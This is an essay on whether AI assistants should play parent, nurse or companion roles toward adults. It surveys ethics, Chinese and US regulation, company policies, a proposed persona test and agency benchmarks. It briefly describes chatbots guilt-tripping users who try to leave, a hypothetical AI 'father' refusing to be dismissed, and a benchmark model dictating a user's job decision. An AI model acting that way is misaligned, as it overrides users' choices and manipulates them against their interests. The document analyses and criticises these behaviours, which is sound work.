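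The caring part of the role creates a dilemma for providers. According to Earp and colleagues, frequent reminders that an AI doesn't really care may disappoint users. Without them, users may come to believe that it has their interests at heart and tell it more than they otherwise would. The problem may be less serious for professional care, because people already know that nurses are paid to look after them. This gives designers a reason to prefer a nurse persona to a parental one, since many people expect unconditional attention from a mother but most patients don't expect it from a nurse.

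Manzini and colleagues judge relationships by the values of benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. They and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) set only a minimum standard, because users may reasonably disagree about what makes a good relationship with an AI, but that standard can still rule things out. Manzini and colleagues distinguish benefit from flourishing, which includes a person's chance to develop into who they want to be. If the assistant cancels Ruth's wine every weekend, her health may improve, but she may be no better at turning down a drink. Feinberg similarly warned that adults who are treated as children will eventually become like children.

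Another difficulty is the lack of established norms. A child's relatives and teachers usually have some idea of when a parent has gone too far. In *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), people with AI companions described being unsure about the rules and boundaries of these relationships. Many of their dilemmas were about romance, and a user with an AI "mother" would have even fewer examples to compare the relationship with.

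### A parent that a company can rewrite

In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) argues that the debate has paid too little attention to who controls the AI. The provider of a companion app can change how the AI behaves without having to answer for it within the conversation, even though the relationship appears to involve only the user and the AI. Lange thinks it is wrong to encourage the trust and commitment of a personal relationship under those conditions, unless other considerations outweigh this.

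On this account, the norms of personal relationships presuppose that each party's contributions come from that party, that no outsider can alter at will how either of them responds, and that no outsider can replace one of them while the relationship appears to continue. AI companions meet none of these conditions. Besides the Replika update, Lange describes how Character.AI tightened its filters in 2023 and 2024, after which characters that users had known for months became evasive. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT much more flattering, then reversed it within days.

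If something similar happened to Ruth's assistant, its strict father persona might start praising her for opening a second bottle. She could complain, but the assistant would have had no part in the decision and couldn't explain or undo it. Lange therefore argues that better behaviour by the AI isn't enough, and that the provider's power needs external limits.

Outsiders affect human relationships too. A care agency can move Mr Hale's nurse to another client or tell her to spend less time with him, but she can object or resign. Lange's argument also seems to apply more strongly to a parent than to a nurse. Hospital patients are used to having a different nurse when the shift changes, whereas much of a parent's value to a child comes from being the same person from day to day.

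### Infantilising older people

Ruth chose her strict father, but a relative or a care home may choose a parental machine for an older person. Philosophers and roboticists were arguing about this well before chat assistants existed. In *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued that robots can't provide genuine care, and that older people who felt cared for by one would be deceived. They also expected robots to reduce older people's human contact.

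Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey raised related concerns in *Granny and the Robots* (2012), including loss of control, loss of liberty, and deception and infantilisation. Infantilising an adult means treating her as a child, in how others speak to her or in what they decide for her. A robot could do this by talking to her in a sing-song voice or stopping her from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard.

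The Sharkeys also saw benefits, since a robot might help people do more for themselves and depend less on staff. Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson (2010), in *Robot Caregivers*, argued that well-designed robots could expand the freedom of both older people and their carers. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper (2014), in *Robot Carers, Ethics, and Older People*, gave priority to autonomy, so a robot should generally let a competent older person take the same kinds of risk as a younger adult. On their view, whether a robot infantilises someone depends largely on what its designers allow it to overrule.

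Another reply is that the critics can themselves be patronising. If an 80-year-old woman knows that a robot has no feelings and enjoys its fussing anyway, it isn't obvious why anyone should protect her from it. Robert Sparrow has argued that a future in which robots care for older people could be bad even if those people were content, because they would lack recognition and respect from other people. This is a good reason to make sure people still visit her, but a weak reason to take away a robot she likes.

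Who chose the persona, and why, matters more. If a housing provider gives every tenant over 70 a motherly voice, it is treating age as a sign of incompetence, as some carers do when they use elderspeak. Mr Hale could reasonably resent this even if the voice never told him to do anything. A tenant who picks the same voice from a menu is not insulted in the same way.

Dementia makes these judgments harder, because some choices may no longer be voluntary enough for a soft paternalist to accept without interfering. But people with dementia don't lose the ability to make all decisions at once. A woman who can't keep track of her medication may still know whether she wants visitors, so needing help with one decision doesn't justify an AI that acts as her parent in all of them.

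### The case for allowing parental roles

A parental assistant could comfort some people. Someone whose parents have died, or were never kind, may like hearing "Have you eaten today?" at the end of a bad day. Earp and colleagues note that AI can be patient and available at any hour, and that people who feel ashamed of a problem may find it easier to talk to an AI than to a human therapist. They also warn that such constant attention could make human relationships seem inadequate. But some people may have no one else to talk to late at night.

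Better adherence to treatment would be another strong reason for using a parental persona. If a woman who lives alone reliably took her insulin when "Mum" reminded her but often ignored a plain alarm, the persona could keep her out of hospital. No trial has shown that an invented parent improves adherence. If one did, it would be hard to justify refusing the persona to a patient who understood what it was and wanted it.

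Ideas about family also vary. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that their account draws on Western traditions, which may not reflect what other cultures consider appropriate. In many families, adults consult their parents about jobs and marriage long after leaving home and don't see this as being treated like children. Some might find a motherly assistant more natural than a neutral one, which could seem cold. However, an invented "Mum" has no shared history with the user. Traditions of caring for ageing parents also suit the persona of an attentive son or daughter better than that of a parent, as in the South Korean chatbot that imitated a patient's relative.

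The most general argument is that adults have a right to choose. People pay personal trainers to shout at them, and people giving up alcohol sometimes ask a friend to be blunt. A law that stopped informed adults from using a strict-father persona, purely for their own good, would be hard paternalism. Critics of parental AI who object to hard paternalism would therefore need another reason for a ban, such as deception or a company's power to exploit its users. A company that declines to offer the persona restricts people much less, because they can look for it elsewhere.

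The user's right to choose the persona also limits what it may do. Ruth can ask for a father who is strict about wine and even argues when she reaches for a third glass. But if she decides, while sober, that she wants the persona to stop, and the assistant replies that she can't dismiss her own father, it is no longer respecting the choice that justified the role.

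## What laws and AI companies now allow assistants to be

The company that runs Ruth's assistant mostly decides whether it may act as her strict father. The laws closest to her request are companion laws, which cover assistants that form emotional relationships with people, and laws on professional titles, which bar software from presenting itself as a licensed nurse or doctor. A parental persona falls partly outside both, because companion laws contain little about giving orders and a parent's authority over an adult doesn't come from a licence.

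### China's ban on virtual relatives

China has gone furthest in naming particular roles that AI may not play. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. One article barred providers from simulating an elderly user's relatives or others in specific relationships with them.

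The regulator and four other agencies issued the final measures in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所) translated the full text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The ban on virtual relatives now covers minors instead of the elderly. Providers may not offer minors virtual family members, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships, and they need a parent's or guardian's consent to offer any other service of this kind to a child under 14. For older users, providers only have to give guidance on healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and respond promptly to questions and requests for help.

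A Chinese company may therefore offer a 74-year-old man a virtual daughter or a virtual mother. The draft would have banned a copy of his real daughter, but less clearly an invented mother. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) described the draft rule as a ban on imitating the user's relatives, which also leaves it unclear whether an invented mother was covered.

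The official aims don't explain why the ban changed. Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) quotes an official who mentioned sound development, national security and people's lawful rights. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (aisafetychina, 2026), a newsletter from Concordia AI, compares the two versions and concludes that the final one dropped requirements that industry would have struggled to meet at scale. It doesn't mention the ban on relatives, but the same explanation would fit, since a provider would have had to stop older users from asking a general companion to act as their son. Another guess is that a ban on family roles seemed at odds with the companionship services for older people that both versions encouraged.

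Imitating a real relative may soon require that person's consent. In April 2026 the same regulator published a separate draft on "digital humans", which covers virtual characters with a recognisable appearance or identity. The draft would require a person's separate consent before anyone used their sensitive personal information to build such a character, and providers would have to delete the character if the person withdrew consent, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. Under that rule, a company that wanted to use the face and voice of Mr Hale's daughter to remind him about his tablets would have to ask her first. Reuters' *China proposes labelling digital humans and banning virtual intimacy for minors* (2026) reports that this draft, too, would ban virtual intimate relationships for under-18s.

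### Which assistants the Chinese measures cover

The final measures apply to services that simulate a person's personality, ways of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve ongoing emotional interaction. The draft lacked the word "ongoing" and the list of exclusions, so it could have covered almost any chatbot.

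Mr Hale's plain reminder, "8:00 tablet not logged", falls outside this definition. An app that called him "sweetheart" and told him every day that it was worried about him would probably fall within it. The nurse version is harder to place because it asks how he is feeling every morning, but its main purpose is to get him to take a tablet.

Chinese lawyers disagree about how to decide which services the measures cover. Duan Zhichao's team at Han Kun treats duration as the key test, which exempts a single customer-service chat but not long-term companionship. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find "emotional interaction" too vague. They suggest looking for four signs: repeated conversations with the same user, replies shaped by that user's history, emotional responses that go beyond the task, and a main purpose of building a relationship rather than getting something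 done. A service need not show all four. They would also have the measures explicitly list simulated relatives, teachers and colleagues as covered services.

Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards, proposed a more mechanical test while the rules were still a draft. As Singer and Sheehan describe it, a conversation would count as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the system detects the user's emotions, it changes its replies in response, and it has a "structured empathetic style". This test would have odd results for caretaking personas. It would cover a neutral-sounding app that noticed Mr Hale was sad and adjusted its replies, but not a motherly app that sent him the same affectionate sentences every day without detecting his mood, because that app could meet only the third condition.

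None of these tests depends on whether the assistant gives orders. A stern father persona that never comforted anyone might fall outside the measures, even if users obeyed it. An assistant that provides health services must also follow the health authorities' rules, which may cover the quality of its instructions but not necessarily its persona.

### Dependence, manipulation and leaving

China's measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services prohibit providers from catering to users excessively in a way that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Accounts of the rule differ on whether a provider must do all of this to break it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins the parts with "and", as City-Yuwa's translation in effect does, while Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations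 on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or". Under the "and" reading, an assistant could make a user unable to plan a weekend without it and still comply, as long as she kept seeing her friends. A separate article may fill some of this gap, because it forbids providers from offering services with the goal of inducing dependence, controlling users' psychology or replacing social contact.

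The rule on manipulation covers emotional pressure and similar methods that lead users to make unreasonable decisions and harm their lawful interests. The draft did not require harm. If an app says "I only want you to be well" to get Mr Hale to take a tablet his doctor prescribed, his decision is hard to call unreasonable. Using the same words to sell him a supplement he doesn't need probably breaks the rule. Duan and his colleagues give improper sales and investment advice as examples.

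These provisions mainly target AI that is too agreeable. In Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), the psychologist Wang Zhechen says children and older adults are more prone to attachment because AI is always available, endlessly patient and "unfailingly compliant". A parental persona could have the opposite fault. Cheng and colleagues found that a chatbot that challenges people can attract as many requests for verdicts as one that flatters them, so a ban on excessive flattery would address only part of the problem.

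The right to leave is more useful against a domineering persona. Providers must offer an easy way out. When a user asks to stop by voice, keyword or button, the provider must end the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user from leaving. An AI father who answered "We're not finished" would break this rule. Xin Yanyan, a researcher interviewed by Legal Affairs Reference, cites foreign research in which chatbots made users feel guilty when they tried to leave.

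Providers also have to make clear that users are talking to an AI, show a pop-up reminder to those who seem too dependent, and mention the time after every two hours of continuous use. 段 and colleagues expect dependence to become much less likely once people know they are talking to a machine. But knowing this may not stop people from deferring, since most participants in Luettgau and colleagues' study said they had followed advice they knew came from an AI.

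The measures give providers a role similar to a caretaker's in emergencies. If a user clearly faces a threat to life or health, or a major financial loss, the provider has to step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A single missed tablet would be unlikely to qualify, but providers have to watch for signs of these dangers in order to act on them. Xin thinks regulators will have to keep working on how to balance users' autonomy with necessary protection.

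Dong and Wang want more protection for adults with intellectual disabilities or mental-health problems, because the measures single out people only by age. They propose that these users name a contact person and that providers get this person's consent before offering emotional companionship. A woman with depression, for example, might need her brother's permission to use a companion that other adults could use freely. Dong and Wang also insist that the contact should not restrict access to the service, which is hard to reconcile with requiring the contact's consent.

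The fines are small for a large company. Regulators can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to $15,000) if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and up to 200,000 yuan if it harms someone's life or health. They can also order the provider to stop the service, which could cost it far more.

Some companies have restricted personas more than the measures require. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported ten days before the measures took effect that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling customised humanlike agents in their assistants, Doubao and Qwen. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, also reported that users had created these agents. Xinhua adds that a third assistant, Yuanbao, suspended its agent features. An adult who had created a strict father persona on one of these services could therefore have lost it,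 although the measures don't forbid such a persona. The companies may have found it simpler to remove the feature than to check every persona and every user's age.

### The title of nurse in the United States

American states have dealt with authority more directly, but only where it comes from a profession. A 2025 Oregon law bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from using nursing titles such as "nurse" and "registered nurse". The reminder that began "it's your medication nurse" would be a problem there, and changing "nurse" to "AI nurse" might not solve it. The Boston hospital that tested a virtual nurse called Louise would have had to describe Louise differently under this law.

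California's AB 489, also from 2025, covers more professions and depends more on the impression a system gives. It applies to companies that develop or deploy AI, and forbids terms, letters or phrases in advertising or in the product that falsely imply a healthcare licence. It also forbids a system from implying that its advice comes from a licensed human. The boards that license health professionals can enforce it. A badge or the letters "RN" after a chatbot's name could clearly violate the law. It is less certain whether a reassuring bedside manner could do so without any title.

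Some states restrict what an assistant does as well as what it is called. A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists can still use it for tasks such as administration. A company can't avoid the law by calling its assistant a "wellness friend" instead of a "therapist" if the assistant still provides therapy.

Title laws protect people from mistaking software for a trained professional, but they don't stop the software from giving the same instructions without the title. An app that calls itself a medication helper can still say "I'd like you to take it now." An app usually needs no healthcare licence to call itself a "coach", and it needs none to call itself "Mum". The case for these laws doesn't depend on evidence that a nurse's title makes people obey a chatbot, because a false claim to be qualified is misleading even if nobody follows the advice.

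### Companion chatbot laws

Another group of state laws covers chatbots that form relationships. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), counted almost 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026. Sixteen states had passed such legislation by the end of July, and ten of the new laws had specific provisions for minors. States focused on children partly because a White House order discouraging burdensome state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

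California's SB 243 and New York's companion law, both from 2025, are among the best known. They define a companion differently, as 董 and 汪 explain:

- California looks for humanlike interaction and a relationship that continues over time. It excludes bots for functions such as customer service, some video-game characters, and voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.
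- New York looks for a system that remembers the user in order to personalise conversations, raises emotional questions without being asked, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes customer service, tools for productivity or research, and systems that businesses use internally.

New York's definition of an AI companion includes asking unprompted questions like "How are you feeling today?" If Mr Hale's AI nurse also remembered his answers and chatted with him about his family, it could count as a companion too. Its provider would then have to tell him that he isn't talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. The provider would also need a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts.

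California also requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicide risk, and to disclose that a chatbot is not human where a reasonable person might mistake it for one. Every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue, and Singer and Sheehan contrast this reliance on lawsuits with China's detailed instructions and central supervision. State legislatures have been so active that requirements enacted in 2025 may already have changed.

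As enacted, neither law bans a "mom" persona for adults or limits how bossy it may be. Lawmakers were responding mainly to suicides and harm to children, which helps explain the omission. JCOTS names four design features associated with emotional and relational risks: flattery, humanlike design, prolonging conversations and making it hard to stop. An assistant's claim to authority isn't among them. The commission recommends default settings that leave room for users' preferences, which would suit Ruth.

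It also argues that separating companion apps from general chatbots makes little sense, because the two share the technology and design that create the risks. A law that covered only apps sold as companions would not apply to a general assistant that a user asked to "be my mum". California's and New York's wording, however, might cover that assistant if it could sustain the relationship.

Where no statute applies, a harmed user may still be able to sue a company over its product's design. A federal court allowed the mother of a Florida teenager who died by suicide to proceed with claims against Character.AI over alleged defects in the app's design. 段 and colleagues note that the court, at that early stage, did not accept that a chatbot's output is automatically protected speech. The parties later settled, so the case did not establish what a company owes an adult who comes to depend on a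 parental persona.

### What the companies permit

AI companies have written more about paternalism than legislators have. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to care about people's long-term well-being without being paternalistic, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy. Under that approach, Claude could tell Ruth that four glasses of wine is a lot, but it should leave the decision to her.

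Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's real interest, but it accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Mr Hale can therefore rely on Claude to remember things for him if that is how he wants to live. When people turn to Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while also caring whether they have other support.

A business that builds on Claude can give it another name and personality, and users can ask for role play within the limits the business sets. Whatever persona the business chooses, Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should not demean users in ways they wouldn't want, or manipulate them against their interests by creating false urgency, making threats or exploiting their emotions. It should also give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

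These limits would allow a motherly persona to give reminders but not to invent an emergency to get the user to comply. They are less clear about whether it may call a user "sweetheart". Mr Hale may find the word demeaning, while Ruth may have asked for it, and an app cannot distinguish between such users on the first day.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions by who gives them. Businesses and users can change the assistant's manner and have it play a character, but they can't override OpenAI's top-level rules. In October 2025 OpenAI added one such rule, "Respect real-world ties", to discourage language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. This rule appears stricter than Anthropic's test in one respect, because it would still apply to a user who, on reflection, wanted to rely on the assistant emotionally. Under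 the Model Spec, the assistant should also provide useful information on medical and legal matters but not advice that requires a licence, which limits what a nurse persona could do.

Those versions of the two documents have no specific rule about playing a parent to an adult. Readers would have to judge from the general principles whether "You're not having another glass, and that's final" is a harmless part that Ruth has asked Claude or ChatGPT to play, or disrespect for her choice. Training may not make a model follow those principles.

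Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas such as health when the aim is to deceive. This would cover a chatbot posing as a real nurse, but may not cover a cartoon nurse that nobody believes is real. Character.AI has added a warning to characters that users name "doctor" or "therapist", advising people not to rely on them for professional advice. The companion app Replika has let users choose a relationship such as friend, partner, sibling or mentor. Users make that choice explicitly, but without knowing from the menu how much authority a "mentor" will claim.

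### Who may assign which role

The table covers assistants for adults. "Business" means a company that builds a service on someone else's model. The entries for American states reflect the laws enacted in 2025.

| Role | Who may assign it | Rules that apply | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Developer, business or user | Usually outside the Chinese measures and the companion laws | How much friendly conversation turns a tool into a companion |
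| Expert | Developer, business or user, without falsely claiming a licence | AB 489 for healthcare; Google's ban on deceptive claims of expertise; OpenAI's limits on licensed advice | How confident an unlicensed "expert" may sound |
| Coach | Developer, business or user | Companion laws if the relationship is ongoing and emotional; limits on therapy in Illinois | How hard a coach may push someone who wants to stop |
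| Nurse | In Oregon, a company can't give an AI the title; in California, it can't falsely imply a licence | Title laws, health rules and possibly companion laws | Whether a user may ask a general assistant to play a nurse in private |
| Parent | User or business, if the model's developer allows it | Companion laws; China's rules on dependence, manipulation and leaving; Anthropic's and OpenAI's general limits | Whether an adult can authorise a persona to overrule them, and for how long |
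| Partner | User or business, if the model's developer allows it | Much the same as for a parent | When affection becomes prohibited encouragement of dependence |

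## How a company could choose and test a relational role

A company still has to decide whether to use a role that the law and the model's developer allow. There appears to be no established standard for this decision. The following procedure combines separate proposals and findings, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Start with a plain tool and name the problem that it fails to solve.
2. List the powers the new role would carry, who granted each one, and how the user can take it back.
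3. Choose the role with the fewest powers that might solve the problem.
4. Compare it with the plain tool, using bad advice as well as good.
5. Repeat the comparison after weeks of use and after every change of model.

The first step rules out some personas quickly. If Mr Hale misses his eight o'clock tablet because he is in the garden and can't hear his phone, he needs a later or louder reminder, and a motherly voice won't help.

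### The powers a role carries

A list of powers specifies what an assistant may do, which words like "nurse" and "parent" don't. For Mr Hale's medication app, the list might look like this.

| Power | Example | Who could grant it | How he could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind | Tells him at nine that the 8:00 tablet isn't logged | Mr Hale | Turn off reminders |
| Advise | Explains what to do about a missed dose | Mr Hale, within his doctor's instructions | Switch to reminders only |
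| Press | Repeats the reminder until he answers | Mr Hale, with a limit on repeats | Say "stop" once |
| Decide | Reorders tablets without asking | Mr Hale, for named medicines | Cancel before the order ships |
| Withhold | Leaves out side effects so as not to worry him | Probably nobody | He can't, if he doesn't know about it |
| Alert others | Tells his daughter that he missed a dose | Mr Hale | Remove her as a contact |

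The person who pays for an app may not be the person it directs. Mr Hale's daughter could buy the app and enter his tablet schedule, but while he is able to decide for himself, she can't consent for him to reports about him. If nobody entitled to grant a power has done so, the company should remove it. The power to withhold something from a user is the hardest to justify, although the user can sometimes grant it in advance, as Ruth does when she asks her assistant to hold late-night wine orders until the morning.

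Users also need to be able to withdraw one of the persona's powers without losing the others. Mr Hale might want to stop the messages to his daughter but keep the reminders. The control should be outside the persona, for instance in a settings menu, so that he can overrule the "nurse" without arguing with it.

Roles can also grow after a user has accepted them. Ding and colleagues want any change of role to be explicit. They warn that a scheduling assistant should not silently become a coach, and that a caregiver-like system should not become a surveillance system. Mr Hale's app would become a surveillance system if an update made it report missed tablets without asking him. To make the change explicit, the app could ask, "Would you like me to tell your daughter when you miss a tablet?" If he said no, the reminders would continue as before.

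Ding and colleagues also propose that stronger interventions, such as blocking an action or calling for help, should require stronger evidence and more human oversight than giving information does. They suggest keeping memories from different relationships separate, so that an assistant doesn't bring something a user said about his marriage into a conversation about work. Their paper doesn't test whether users would notice or understand these limits.

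### A test with good and bad advice

A company can test a persona better by mixing deliberately wrong advice with good advice and measuring how well people tell them apart. If it measured only how many people followed the advice, a persona would also score higher for getting people to follow bad advice.

The test needs neutral, warm, authoritative, and both warm and authoritative versions of the same assistant, all giving identical information. Participants could use a short leaflet to manage an imaginary patient's medicines, so that nobody takes real medicine. Most of the assistant's advice would agree with the leaflet, but some would contradict it. For example, the assistant might tell them to give two tablets in the evening to make up for a missed one, when the leaflet says never to double a dose. Participants must be able to spot the mistake, because otherwise following it would show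 only that they lacked information. The researchers should explain the deception afterwards.

Suppose the neutral version and the warm, authoritative "caretaker" produced these invented results.

| Version | Followed sound advice | Followed flawed advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Caretaker | 85% | 55% | 30 points |

Users follow both kinds of advice more often from the caretaker, but the neutral assistant does better on the gap between the two rates because its users are more selective.

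Which version does more good also depends on how often the advice is wrong and how much harm it does. If five in every 100 pieces of advice are flawed, the caretaker's users follow about 14 more sound pieces than the neutral assistant's users and about one more flawed piece. The caretaker then does more good unless following a flawed piece does more than about 11 times as much harm as following a sound piece does good. If 20 in every 100 are flawed, that threshold falls to 2.4 times. A company can't make this calculation without knowing its assistant's error rate, and a warm persona may raise that rate, as Ibrahim and colleagues found when they trained models to be warmer.

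The gap also combines people's skill at judging advice with their general willingness to follow it. Signal detection theory separates the two by converting each percentage into a position on a bell-shaped curve and subtracting the position for flawed advice from the one for sound advice. The result is 1.05 for the neutral assistant and 0.91 for the caretaker, a fall of 13%, compared with 25% for the gap. On this measure, the imaginary caretaker made people slightly worse at telling good advice from bad and much more willing to follow either.

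### How many people the test needs

Real differences may be smaller than the invented ones. Suppose 30% of people follow a piece of flawed advice from the neutral assistant and 40% follow it from the caretaker. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference in either direction. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

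n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The test needs about 350 people per version, or 1,400 for all four, if each person responds to one piece of flawed advice. Distinguishing a 40-point gap from a 30-point gap would take about 620 people per version, even if everyone responded to one sound and one flawed piece of advice and the two responses were unrelated. Testing whether adding warmth changes authority's effect on responses to flawed advice by ten points would take about 700 people per version.

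Those numbers help explain why existing research leaves so much open. Saunderson and Nejat compared a robot experimenter with a robot helper using 16 people per role, and Hwang and colleagues had 11 people in total. A company with a million users could run the larger test in an afternoon, but it would need the users' consent and should never send them flawed advice about their real medicines.

### Felt control and later decisions

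The company should also ask people how much each decision felt like their own and how easy it would have been to refuse. Ratings are better for this than intentional binding. Asking people why they followed the advice would help separate deference from mere compliance.

To measure dependence, the company would have to let people use the assistant for several weeks and then give them similar decisions to make alone. It should compare their results with those of people who used the neutral version and people who had no assistant. Without the last group, the company couldn't tell whether every version had made people less capable. Ding and colleagues suggest checking whether users can explain why the agent recommended something, what the alternatives were and what it was unsure about. If Mr Hale can say what his tablet is for and when he shouldn't take it, he is better able to catch a mistake.

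Ding and colleagues would also not let a good average make up for a severe failure. Under that rule, a persona that increased adherence by ten points would still fail if it contacted a user's daughter after he had told it not to.

### Making answers less oracular

A company can also change how much of a decision its assistant takes over, whatever role it plays. Cheng and colleagues call an answer oracular if it gives the user an interpretation, decision or script instead of helping them reach their own. If a user asks "Should I do a PhD?", an oracular assistant recommends doing one. A less oracular assistant might describe what PhD programmes involve or ask what the user hopes to get out of a PhD.

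The researchers first added a sentence about the user's goal to each question. Telling the model that the user wanted to work the matter out personally made its answers less oracular, and telling it that the user wanted a fast answer made them more oracular. When the models had to infer the goal, the three commercial models inferred that the user wanted a fast answer 49 to 58% of the time, compared with 0 to 8% for four smaller open models. A vaguer instruction to think about the user's long-term goals did not work.

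The researchers also retrained the four open models with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer from each pair it is shown. The favoured answers were less oracular versions written by another AI. The retraining reduced oracular answers about as much as the added sentence did, so a business that builds on someone else's model can get much of the benefit from its instructions alone.

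People may not like the result. Cheng and colleagues showed 198 people pairs of answers, one from an original model and one from its retrained version. One group, asked only which answer they preferred, chose the less oracular one 46% of the time. A separate group, told to imagine wanting to reason about the situation themselves, chose it 53% of the time. Both figures are close to half, and the second is only weak evidence of a preference, because each person judged ten pairs and the analysis appears to have treated every judgment as independent. The questions also came from other people's chats, so the raters had no decision of their own at stake. Still, a company that chose between the versions by asking users which answer they liked would probably have kept the oracular one.

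Automated measures have a similar bias. A program that scores answer quality gave the lowest marks to the models that had become least oracular. The researchers think this is partly because those models asked more clarifying questions. A nurse who asked "How have you been feeling on these tablets?" before giving advice might lose marks for the same reason.

Cheng and colleagues asked the 52 people who had donated their chat histories how an AI should answer subjective personal questions. Twenty-four wanted an equal balance between being told what to do and being helped to decide, 22 leaned towards being helped to decide, and six leaned towards being told what to do. These answers are a reason to offer a setting with a balanced default rather than ban direct answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could also check in with users periodically. An assistant might tell Ruth that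 she had asked it to settle nine arguments with her sister that month, and ask whether she wanted to keep using it that way.

### Benchmarks for human agency

Before testing a persona on people, a company can test it on simulated users, which is cheaper and puts nobody at risk. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench*, a set of 3,000 such tests, and ran it on 25 models. The tests measure how well a model supports human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future through their actions. There are 500 tests for each of six behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and encouraging learning. One AI model wrote the simulated users' messages, and another marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for specific faults.

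The two most relevant to caretaking are leaving important decisions to the user and maintaining social boundaries. In the first, a user asks the model to make a major life decision and says they will act on its answer. The average score was 39%, and a typical reply hesitated but then recommended a course of action. Developers' scores ranged from 18% for xAI's models to 60% for Anthropic's.

In the second, a user proposes a personal or professional relationship and explains why it would help. Ruth's "Be my strict dad about drinking" is close to this. A model loses points if it agrees, if it claims abilities it doesn't have (such as checking in on its own initiative), or if it doesn't mention its limits and the risk of emotional dependence. Three Claude 3.5 models scored between 89 and 94%, but the later Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24%.

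A persona can score lower without being worse for users. The scoring is based on the assumption that agreeing to such a relationship tends to reduce agency, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people would disagree, particularly about a product designed as a companion. Any persona that accepted Ruth's request would lose points, even one that held her late orders exactly as she asked. When 468 people marked some of the same replies, they often disagreed. The researchers say developers should not treat the scores as a target. The tests are more useful for finding replies that someone at the company should read.

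HumanAgencyBench also scores a single reply to a single message, so it can't show what happens when a user keeps pushing. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, adapted it and 25 other benchmarks to six-turn conversations. They tested ten recent models in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. The models showed desirable behaviours in 69% of the relevant conversations and avoided harmful ones in 53%. They did worse on agency and purpose, showing desirable behaviours in 56% and avoiding harmful ones in 44%.

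In one of these conversations, a simulated user was choosing between a secure but dull job and an offer in another city. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra first offered a way to compare the two. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, the model replied, "Turn down this offer." The user challenged this, and the model admitted that it had been too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs. The model took over the decision even without a persona. A test that examined only its last message would have missed the instruction to turn down the offer.

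Models did particularly badly on pet names, avoiding them in only 13% of the conversations that tested for them. ImpactBench uses three scenarios for each behaviour, each in a teenage and an adult version, so ten models produce just 60 conversations, and the researchers designed many of the scenarios to provoke the fault. The result therefore doesn't mean that most users of ordinary assistants get called "sweetheart", but it suggests that a company that doesn't want endearments should test for them, even if it never asked for a caretaking persona.

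The scoring is also uneven. On four measures that several experts checked, the AI judge matched the expert majority 83% of the time, but pairs of experts agreed with each other only 44 to 73% of the time, depending on the measure. Across a wider sample, reviewers considered the example conversations an adequate test of the behaviour in 20 of 33 assessments. Every model failed every test for one kind of harmful interference with users' planning, a result that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say needs an audit before anyone attributes it to the models. Neither benchmark can measure whether a real person would have obeyed.

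### Whether the role holds

A persona that passes these tests might still change during a long conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, as they played 275 characters. The characters differed most along a range with roles such as consultant and reviewer at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The models' default assistant was close to the consultants. The researchers subtracted the characters' average activity from the default assistant's average and used the result to measure how far a model had moved from its usual role.

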